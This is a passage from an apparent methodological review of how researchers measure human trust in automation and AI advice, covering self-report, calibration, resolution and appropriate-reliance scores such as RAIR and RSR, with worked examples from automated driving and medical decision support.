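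The labels often come from self-report. In the driving dataset *TRUCE-AV* (2025), the "ground truth" for the heart-rate and gaze recordings is the number from 1 to 10 that participants entered on a console when asked about their trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) takes its labels from a trust questionnaire and acknowledges that the cutoff between high and low trust is arbitrary. If the cutoff is 4, scores of 3.9 and 4.1 get opposite labels, while scores of 4.1 and 7 get the same one.

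A classifier that matched such labels perfectly would also reproduce their errors. If passengers exaggerate their trust to please the experimenter, the classifier will learn to predict exaggerated trust, so it cannot show whether people's reports match what they feel. It could still help estimate how a passenger would have answered at a moment between two questions, if it works on people whose data it was not trained on.

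### Trust over time

A questionnaire at the end of a trip gives one score for an attitude that may have changed several times. One solution is to ask a single question repeatedly during the trip. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) used an intercom to ask 40 people in a driving simulator "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times per drive. In experiments with robots in 2012 and 2013, Desai and colleagues used an even shorter method, having people indicate only whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

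Ratings plotted against time form a trust curve. To summarise it, a researcher can calculate the area under the curve, which Kohn and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Yang and colleagues. If a person gives ratings $T_1, \dots, T_n$ at times $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the area is approximately

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{T_i+T_{i+1}}{2}\,(t_{i+1}-t_i)$$

and dividing it by the length of the trip gives the average level of trust. Suppose two passengers take a 40-minute trip and rate their trust from 1 to 7 every ten minutes. The automated driver swerves once for each of them, early in one trip and late in the other.

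| | Start | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min | Area | Average over trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early swerve | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 170 | 4.25 |
| Late swerve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 220 | 5.50 |

Both passengers lost four points of trust, but the early swerve looks worse when measured by area, and the late one looks worse by final rating because the second passenger's trip ended before their trust could recover. Ebinger and colleagues think a similar difference in measurement explains why earlier experiments disagreed about whether early or late failures are worse, since one used a questionnaire at the end and another added up changes during the task. When they compared the ratings just before and just after a failure, trust fell by an average of 31% for early failures and 35% for late ones, which was not a significant difference.

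Up-or-down reports can also mislead because they leave out the size of each change. The first passenger would report one fall and three rises. If the researcher counts each as one point, the passenger seems to finish two points above where they started, although their trust has only returned to its starting value of 6. More frequent reports would reduce this error because a large fall would be more likely to show up as several downward steps.

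### Why behaviour alone does not identify trust

Inferring trust from behaviour is a case of what psychologists call the reverse inference problem, or the inverse problem. For a passenger who leaves the automated driver on, the argument runs as follows:

1. Trust could explain the passenger's behaviour, because people tend to use systems that they trust.
2. Other causes could produce the same behaviour without trust. The passenger may be too busy to drive, under orders, lazy or unable to drive at all.
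3. Behaviour is evidence of trust only to the extent that people who trust the car are more likely to behave this way than people who don't.
4. When one of the other causes is strong, both groups are about equally likely to leave the automation on.
5. So the behaviour alone does not show whether the passenger trusts the car.

Suppose half of all passengers trust the car, and 90% of those who trust it leave the automation on. If passengers choose freely and only 20% of those who distrust it leave the automation on, 82% of the people using the automation trust the car, so the usage log is evidence of trust. If an employer's order raises the 20% to 90%, the share falls to 50%, the same as among all passengers, and the log gives the researcher no new information about trust.

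The second step is well supported. Ranes and colleagues had 17 army aviators handle four tasks at once and let them hand any of the tasks to automation. The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when they reported a higher workload. Without a prompt, their choice depended heavily on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Someone who thinks poorly of the automation may therefore still use it because they think even less of their own skill.

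The same argument applies to physiological measures. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) uses one set of recordings, including skin conductance, to calculate both a "Cognitive-Load Index" and a "Trust Index". The trust index also uses task performance, but a change in skin conductance alone cannot show whether cognitive load or trust has changed.

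Experimenters can weaken the fourth step by giving participants a free choice, keeping the workload constant and putting something at stake. They can also ask participants about trust, as Kohn and colleagues recommend, and check whether the answers match the behaviour.

### How well reported trust predicts reliance

On average, reported trust is only weakly related to reliance. Patton collected 25 correlations between people's reported trust and how much they used or agreed with automation. They ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15 (.16 when weighted by number of participants), so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If trust and reliance are both normally distributed, a correlation of .15 means that the more trusting of two randomly chosen people will also be the heavier user about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The published version of the review,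 *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), likewise concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily rely on automation more.

Inconsistent measures weaken correlations, but probably not enough to explain this result. If the trust ratings had a reliability of .8 and the behavioural measure .6, the underlying correlation would be $.15/\sqrt{.8 \times .6}$, or about .22.

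More recent experiments mostly agree. In *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026), 149 people judged patterns in abstract figures with advice from an AI, and the correlations between trust and reliance were "notably low". Participants followed the advice about as often as the experimenters had told them it would be right. Among the aviators, scores on the Jian scale did not predict how long they kept the automation on, whether they delegated or whether they followed prompts, although a study of 17 people could easily miss a modest relationship. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance among dermatologists, a correlation of about .24.

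*Transparent systems, opaque results* is one exception. It found correlations of .59 and .67 between trust and compliance in two groups using an automated aid that advised them on manoeuvres. At .67, the more trusting of two people would be the more compliant about 73% of the time. It is not clear why the relationship is so much stronger in some tasks than in others, so testers have good reason to measure it in their own task rather than assume it.

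Trust and reliance can also change together even if they correlate poorly across people. Ebinger and colleagues compared a sunny drive with one in heavy rain. In the rain, the car sometimes swerved slightly and drivers believed they could lose half their pay. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. Drivers took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3, and the share of time they spent looking at a video instead of the road fell from 42% to 27%. But these averages do not show that the least trusting drivers took control most often, and rain and swerving are reasons to watch the road regardless of how much a driver trusts the car.

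Even average trust and average reliance can respond differently to the same change in reliability. Patton and Wickens found that improving a system's reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. In an experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*), an aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's reliance followed these changes, but trust did not differ between the groups.

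### The case for recording behaviour anyway

This may matter little to someone who wants to prevent accidents. A driver who is watching a video when the car swerves is in danger regardless of how they would answer a trust questionnaire, and researchers can record where the driver looks without interrupting the drive.

The point about danger is right and is a good reason to record behaviour in any safety test. Interruption is less of a problem than it seems. Pausing a task to ask questions can change it, but Schrills and colleagues found that neither the timing nor the length of a trust questionnaire affected how often people followed the AI or how quickly they worked. Drivers can also answer a short question aloud without stopping the simulator.

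A tester who takes this view should report the result as reliance, not trust. The difference matters when conditions change. A delivery driver ordered to use the automation is as exposed to its failures as a driver who trusts it, but may switch it off as soon as the employer withdraws the order. Researchers also cannot tell from the log whether taking over was a mistake unless they know what the car would have done otherwise, so studies of over-reliance score each decision against a known correct answer.

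## Calibrated trust: comparing trust with the system's performance

Testers judge calibration, the match between trust and trustworthiness, by comparing a passenger's trust with how well the car drives. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust as a diagonal line, over-trust above it and under-trust below it.

Suppose the automated driver succeeds, meaning that it finishes the trip without a dangerous error, on 95% of trips on flat land and 60% of trips in the mountains. If 80% of trips are on flat land, its overall success rate is

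$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

A passenger who expects the car to succeed 88% of the time on any road underestimates it by 7 percentage points on flat land and overestimates it by 28 in the mountains. A tester who knows only the overall success rate would still judge the passenger perfectly calibrated, because flat trips are four times as common and the two errors cancel out.

The mistake lowers the passenger's success rate. Suppose they succeed on 85% of trips when they drive themselves, whatever the road. Since the automation's overall rate of 88% is higher, they leave it on all the time and succeed on 88% of trips. If they used it only on flat land and drove the other trips themselves, they would succeed on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93% of trips.

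### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. A passenger who expects an 88% success rate everywhere has no resolution, because their trust doesn't change with the system's capability.

The table compares this passenger with three others. Each of them uses the automation wherever they expect it to do better than their own 85%.

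| Passenger | Expected success on flat land | Expected success in mountains | Average size of error, weighted by trips | Trips that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 88% | 88% | 11.2 points | 88% |
| Pessimistic | 75% | 40% | 20 points | 85% |
| Optimistic | 99% | 80% | 7.2 points | 93% |
| Calibrated | 95% | 60% | 0 points | 93% |

The pessimistic passenger has excellent resolution, since their trust drops by 35 points in the mountains, as much as the car's performance does. But their trust is 20 points too low on both roads, and they never switch the automation on. Telling them that the car is better than they think would help. The same message would not help the uniform passenger, who needs to learn that the car is much worse on steep roads.

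Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right moment. A passenger with high functional specificity might trust the car's braking but not its steering on hairpin bends. A passenger with high temporal specificity would trust the car less when fog came down and regain that trust when it lifted. Lee and See's definition of temporal specificity covers both such changes in the situation and moment-to-moment changes in the automation itself.

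### Measuring trustworthiness for each condition

Liebherr and colleagues define calibration for one user, one system and one scenario at a time. They call trust in a system calibrated overall only if it is calibrated for all users in all scenarios. Nobody could check every case, but the definition rules out using the 88% average as the benchmark. Their definition of trustworthiness is less useful here because a system either meets the user's requirements or does not, which gives no level to compare trust with. A success rate for each condition gives such a level, but it omits properties such as privacy and fairness that are on official lists of what makes a system trustworthy.

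Measuring the rates that matter most takes a lot of driving. If a tester logs 100 trips in the usual mix, the overall success rate of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points. But only 20 of those trips are in the mountains, and 12 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%, so the tester could not tell whether a passenger who expects 75% success there over-trusts the car. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 200 mountain trips. It is therefore better to test rare conditions more often than they occur in ordinary use and reweight the results afterwards.

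### A rating is not a probability

The four passengers stated their trust as a percentage. Most questionnaires produce a rating instead, and 5 out of 7 is not a probability. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, but treating the lowest rating as zero gives (5 − 1)/(7 − 1), or 67%. If the car succeeds 69% of the time in some condition, the passenger appears to over-trust it under the first conversion and under-trust it under the second. Neither conversion is justified, because nothing in the questionnaire ties a 5 to any success rate. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) conclude in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that trust and capability lie on different underlying scales and that researchers cannot compare them directly.

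One way to avoid this problem is to ask people for a forecast, much as the TPS-HRI does for robots: "Of the next 100 mountain trips, how many will the car complete safely?" The objection is that a forecast is a belief about performance, whereas trust is an attitude, and someone might expect the car to complete 95 of those trips safely and still feel reluctant to get in.

People may not clearly separate their trust in a system from how accurate they expect it to be. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. For each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and they had difficulty telling the three apart. This suggests that a tester loses little by asking people to forecast accuracy instead of rating their trust, at least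 with lay people who have no stake in the diagnosis.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these judgements and the AI's actual performance on the images each person had seen. Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because participants had little evidence to judge from: one extra error among 15 cases changes the AI's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. Some participants had learned beforehand that small distortions of an image, such as blurring or rotation, could change the AI's prediction a lot. This was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, and only for ratings of individual cases.

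Simulations avoid the units problem. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a calibration error of 33.20 for teams with an unreliable robot and 8.93 for teams with a high workload. The operators are simulated too, so their trust is a number in the program and the error can be calculated exactly. But these figures follow from the rules the modellers chose, so they are not evidence of how closely real people's trust tracks a robot's performance.

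### How researchers have measured calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers published from 1992 onwards on attempts to calibrate people's trust. They excluded studies that only tried to raise or lower it.

Most researchers compared groups and took higher trust in a reliable system than in an unreliable one as a sign of calibration. But people could pass this test while trusting both systems too much or both too little, because a difference between groups shows only that people noticed some difference between the systems.

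Other researchers correlated trust with reliability across several levels of reliability. This uses more of the data, but the correlation stays the same if everyone's trust is 20 points too low or changes half as much as it should. With only two conditions, anyone who trusts the car more on flat land has a perfect correlation.

In 18 papers, researchers compared what people did with the ideal behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could delegate images to an automated aid. The researchers knew the aid's reliability and how participants earned credit, so they could calculate how many images a participant should delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust.

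Comparing behaviour with an ideal solves the units problem, because both are numbers of images. But it measures reliance, which may not reflect trust, since a participant may delegate 18 images just to save effort. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ.

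Wischnewski and colleagues advise against group comparisons in particular and recommend a measure that can identify over-trust and under-trust. A forecast for each condition can identify both and doesn't require an assumption about why people delegate.

The studies suggest that people notice differences in reliability but adjust their trust too little. Some found too much trust in unreliable systems and too little in reliable ones, which is consistent with poor resolution. Participants who knew the reliability but avoided the ends of the rating scale would produce the same pattern. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only a few recruited experts. Only two came from medicine, partly because many health researchers had tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do.

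### Proposals for how much trust is enough

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed ranges for judging from a questionnaire score alone whether trust is too low, adequate or too high. The ranges apply to the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine items scored from 1 to 5. A score of 2.30 or less means under-trust, 2.31 to 3.60 is adequate, and 3.61 or more means over-trust.

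Beltrão and colleagues derived the ranges from surveys of 711 people who had watched a video about police facial recognition and 227 who had watched one about biometric payments. Respondents filled in the questionnaire and picked a phrase to describe their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They treated complete trust as a sign of over-trust and set the upper limit near the average questionnaire score of people who reported it.

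Beltrão and colleagues did not measure how well either system worked, so their ranges can describe trust scores but can't yet test whether trust is calibrated. A passenger who scores 3 for mountain driving would have "adequate" trust whether the car succeeds there 60% of the time or 10%. The ranges also don't separate the phrases well. In the larger survey, people who said they trusted the system completely averaged 3.68, and the reported standard error implies that around 45% of them scored below 3.61 if their scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers say that the ranges are not normative and that further research should check whether "adequate" trust is really appropriate.

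*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a chatbot and estimates both the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each as a number between 0 and 1. The trust estimate gives about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepts the chatbot's output and the rest to ratings. If the gap between the two estimates exceeds a threshold, the program displays a warning and changes the chatbot's instructions.

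In 15 trial sessions on hiring, finance and law, the program detected gaps as intended, but it based its initial estimate of trustworthiness on a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the specific task. Although its estimates of trust and trustworthiness both use a scale from 0 to 1, they aren't comparable, because an observer judged how serious each event was and the program converted those judgements using fixed weights. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a program should compare the underlying evidence instead of two single numbers.

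### After a software update

Even perfectly calibrated trust may stop matching the system's performance over time. Liebherr and colleagues point out that a system's trustworthiness changes over its life as engineers modify and repair it and as its sensors age. A software update can change it overnight, while the passenger's trust is still based on trips with the old version.

Suppose a passenger's trust is the share of past flat-land trips that succeeded, which is 190 out of 200, or 95%. An update then reduces the car's success rate on flat land to 80%, so the passenger would do better to drive. Over the next 20 trips, the car succeeds 16 times. The passenger's trust is now 206/220, or 94%, and they are still using the automation.

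*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) also represents trust as a belief that changes with each success or failure, but it allows for forgetting. If every new trip reduced the weight of all earlier trips by 10%, the passenger's trust would be about 82% after those 20 trips, and they would take over. But a forgetful passenger overreacts to failures when the car hasn't changed. A single failure would cut their trust from 95% to 85.5%, nearly enough to make them give up on a car that still works well. Wen and Mounir applied their model only to simulated drivers, so testers can't learn from it how fast real drivers forget.

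In one experiment described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants adjusted slowly to changes in reliability. Those who saw it fall from 100% to 80% rated the system as less reliable than people who had 80% throughout, while those who saw it improve underestimated the improvement. If drivers react the same way, they will be slow to notice a bad update, then overcorrect, and they will under-trust the car after a good one. Wischnewski and colleagues also cite evidence that continually updated reliability information helps more than a fixed figure. A tester should at least record the software version with every calibration result and repeat the test when an update affects how the car drives.

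### Does calibrated trust give the best results?

Most of this research assumes that people do best when their trust matches the system's reliability. The optimistic passenger in the table is a counterexample. They overestimate the car by 4 points on flat land and by 20 in the mountains, yet they do as well as the calibrated passenger, because their 80% estimate for the mountains is still below their own 85%. To choose between driving and delegating, a person only needs to judge correctly which is better.

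Calibrated trust isn't sufficient either. A passenger who knows the car's success rates exactly, but wrongly believes their own success rate is 97%, will never use the automation. Success rates also don't measure how bad the failures are. If the car's failures on flat land were four times as harmful as the passenger's, its 5 failures in 100 trips would do more damage than the passenger's 15.

Trusting a system less than its performance warrants can even help when the person and the system share evidence. Suppose a driver suspects ice because the thermometer reads 1°C, and the car then warns of ice based on the same reading. A driver who treats the warning as independent confirmation counts the reading twice, an error called correlation neglect. Giving the warning too little weight would partly offset this error.

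Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work this out for yes-or-no decisions. They express the person's evidence as a number $\ell_H$ and the AI's as $\ell_A$. Each is positive if the evidence favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no", and stronger evidence has a larger magnitude. A person who ignores the overlap calculates

$$\hat\ell = \ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

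and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Here $\beta$ is trust in the sense of a weight on the AI's evidence, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. At $\beta = 1$ the person takes the AI's evidence at face value. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI is weak enough, its help makes the person less accurate than they would be alone whenever

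$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

With full trust, this can happen once more than half of the AI's evidence is redundant; at $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold rises to three-quarters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier model, separates the harm of double-counting from the loss that even a careful person would suffer because redundant evidence is worth less.

The benefit of under-trust is small, however. Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, the AI is right 69.1% of the time, and the overlap is 0.9. By the formulas of Kong and colleagues, the person's accuracy with the AI is 75.3% at full trust and 76.1% at $\beta = 0.2$. The same formulas imply that full trust can lower a person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Under-trust beats full trust only if the AI is less accurate than the person, so this benefit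 does not justify ignoring a more accurate AI.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the part they analysed, workers first answered alone and then saw an answer from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both language models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, even though workers gave its evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight ($\beta = 0.285$).

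The case for some under-trust remains theoretical, since under-trust did not protect these workers. Both language models were more accurate than the workers were on their own, and the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect.

Kong and colleagues simulated how better-calibrated trust would have affected accuracy. When worker and AI disagreed, their rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers. This would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone.

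With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues say this is because the workers, unlike the rule, could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Someone who can recognise individual bad answers may do better than a rule based on the system's usual reliability. Researchers have to score decisions one at a time to measure that skill.

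## Appropriate reliance: scoring decisions case by case

Appropriate reliance means telling a system's good output from its bad output and acting accordingly. A driver relies appropriately on a car's ice warnings if they slow down for the correct ones and ignore the false ones. Appropriate reliance concerns what the driver does with each warning, while calibrated trust concerns how dependable they think the warnings are.

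Judging each case separately only helps if the system's errors are recognisable. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the car's errors were random, the driver could do no better than always go with whichever is right more often, the driver or the car. But if the car regularly mistakes wet roads for icy ones, a driver who knows this can ignore ice warnings on wet roads and may do better than either would alone.

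### Deciding before and after the advice

Most researchers use a two-step protocol from psychological studies of how people take advice. The participant makes a decision, sees the system's advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that scored appropriate reliance and found this protocol in 20 of them. Four studies showed participants the advice from the start, and some of these also used the two-step protocol.

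Suppose a tester shows a driver 200 photographs of roads and asks whether each road is icy. The driver answers, sees the car's answer and answers again. The tester has measured every road surface and so knows the ground truth. The results are as follows:

- In 100 cases, the driver and the car are both right, and the driver keeps the right answer.
- In 15 cases, both are wrong, and the driver keeps the wrong answer.
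- In 60 cases, the driver is wrong at first and the car is right. The driver corrects 42 of these mistakes.
- In 25 cases, the driver is right at first and the car is wrong. The driver holds on to the right answer in 15.

The driver's first answers are right 62.5% of the time, and the car's answers are right 80% of the time. The driver's final answers are right in 157 cases (100 + 42 + 15), or 78.5%.

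The driver ended up agreeing with the car in 142 of the 160 cases where it was right, but had got 100 of those right unaided. Without the first answers, the tester would know only the first figure, which looks like good judgement. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for recording the first decision. It shows whether bad advice caused an error, by leading a doctor to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis, or only matched a mistake the doctor had already made.

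The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis describe three views on how to score them.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Driver's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
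| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 42 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
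| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Two of the outcomes never occur for this driver. There are only two possible answers, so the driver could reach those outcomes only by abandoning an answer that the car had just confirmed.

### Three views of the same decisions

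Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, in which researchers compare the final decision with the advice and ignore what the person first thought. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. This is the only one of the three views that works when participants see the advice from the start. But the 15 mistakes the driver shared with the car count as over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change the driver's answer. The driver follows wrong advice in 25 of 40 cases, an over-reliance rate of 62.5%. If the tester removed the 15 photographs that both got wrong, the rate would fall to 40%, with no change in how the driver treated the other advice.

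Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view, which 10 other studies also take. They score only the cases where the person's first decision differs from the advice, because when the two match, it isn't clear which one the person relied on.

This is the better view for studying how people respond to advice, but it leaves out shared mistakes, which matter for safety. Without the car's agreement, the driver might have looked again at some of those 15 photographs. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) associates such mistakes with complacency. The car will also skid on the ice whether or not the driver would have made the same mistake alone.

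Two of the studies take the dominance view, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues developed in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023). This view concerns a system's influence on people's judgement and whether that influence is good or bad. The bad kind is automation bias, as when the driver gives up a right answer for the car's wrong one. The good kind is "algorithm appreciation", as when the driver corrects a mistake under the car's influence.

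This view's terms are confusing because "over-reliance" covers any switch to the system's answer, even one that corrects a mistake, which is called "beneficial over-reliance". On the other two views, over-reliance is always an error, so readers who find an over-reliance rate in a paper need to check which view the researchers took. Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by publishing the number of cases for each of the eight outcomes, from which anyone can calculate the other scores.

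### The formulas

The appropriateness view has two main scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is the share of a person's initial mistakes that they correct when the advice is right. RSR is the share of their right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}=\frac{42}{60}=0.70$$

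$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{right first decisions kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}=\frac{15}{25}=0.60$$

The other common measures for decisions with fixed options are also fractions of the same 200 cases.

| Measure | Formula | Driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 167/200 = 83.5% |
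| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 52/85 = 61.2% |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 25/40 = 62.5% |
| Under-reliance (traditional) | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 18/160 = 11.3% |
| Over-reliance (initial disagreements only) | 1 − RSR | 10/25 = 40% |
| Under-reliance (initial disagreements only) | 1 − RAIR | 18/60 = 30% |
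| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final decisions after disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 57/85 = 67.1% |

The agreement and switch fractions measure reliance but not whether it is appropriate. The driver's 52 switches include 10 from a right answer to a wrong one, and the switch fraction counts them the same as the 42 corrections.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice:

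$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose the driver guesses that a mountain road will take 40 minutes, the car predicts 60, and the driver revises the guess to 55. The driver has moved 15 of the 20 minutes toward the car's prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight doesn't measure whether 55 is closer to the truth than 40 was. On a yes-or-no question, the weight is undefined if the driver already agreed with the car. Otherwise, it is 0 if they keep their answer and 1 if they switch.

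Small differences in a formula can change the result a lot. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct initial answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. This gives the driver an over-reliance rate of 10/85, or 11.8%, compared with 62.5% or 40% under the other definitions. The appendix also prints the weight of advice formula with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would turn the driver's 0.75 into 1.33.

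Rates like RAIR and RSR are also less precise because they use only some of the decisions, as Campagner and colleagues point out. The driver's RSR comes from 25 cases and is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 77%. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each participant received wrong advice only eight times, so someone who was right at first in half of those cases would have an RSR based on four decisions. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing groups than for judging one person.

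### Stubbornness can look like good judgement

A person who never changes their mind has a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, while someone who always follows the advice has the opposite scores. Neither person is telling good advice from bad, so a high value on one score is little evidence of appropriate reliance without the other.

A simple check is to compare how often people switch when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The driver switches in 70% of disagreements when the car is right and 40% when it is wrong. The gap of 30 percentage points suggests that the driver can, to some extent, tell right advice from wrong advice.

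Schemmer and colleagues' experiment looks different when each decision is scored separately. They asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI's answer.

| Group | Switched when advice was right (RAIR) | Switched when advice was wrong (1 − RSR) | Gap | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
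|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in the advice-only group switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so their RSR of 72% is better explained by a tendency to keep their first answer than by an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret it. Highlighting words seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong a little better, although the rise in RAIR was only just significant (p = .05).

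It was also reasonable for participants to be sceptical. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Its advice was no better than a coin toss unless participants could tell when to follow it.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a more extreme result from 223 dermatologists who classified skin lesions. Their average RAIR was 10% and their average self-reliance was 86%. So when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer about 14% of the time, slightly more than the 10% rate at which they corrected their mistakes when the AI was right. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

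High agreement can hide the same problem. Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time. For clinicians reading MRI scans, the odds of wrongly keeping their own answer were 6.94 times the odds of rightly adopting the AI's. The same formula gives a ratio of 0.37 for the driver, who corrected more mistakes than they kept.

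Changes to the advice can also raise one score while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case, which gave a higher RAIR. But they also followed wrong advice more often with those examples than with no explanation at all, which gave a lower RSR.

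A single combined score makes such a change look like progress. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall score. The driver could raise their accuracy from 78.5% to 80% by always agreeing with the car and ignoring the photographs.

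Schemmer and colleagues have a stricter test that this strategy would fail. They say that people rely appropriately on an AI only if the two together perform better than either would alone:

$$P_{\text{human with AI}}>\max(P_{\text{human}},\,P_{\text{AI}})$$

Their participants did not pass, because their accuracy after the advice was not significantly different from their accuracy before it. The driver also fails, with 78.5% accuracy against the car's 80%, but would pass by correcting 46 mistakes instead of 42. Passing is a sensible goal for a team but a crude measure of a person, because the driver improved by 16 percentage points with the car's help and still gets the same result as someone who ignored it.

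### Following too often or at the wrong times

The driver did worse than the car alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, but they also followed most of its wrong answers, which suggests that they should follow it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes the question of how often a person should follow the advice with the question of which cases they should follow it in.

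Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. For the driver, this is the switch fraction of 61.2%. Guo and colleagues compare this level with that of a rational person who has the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

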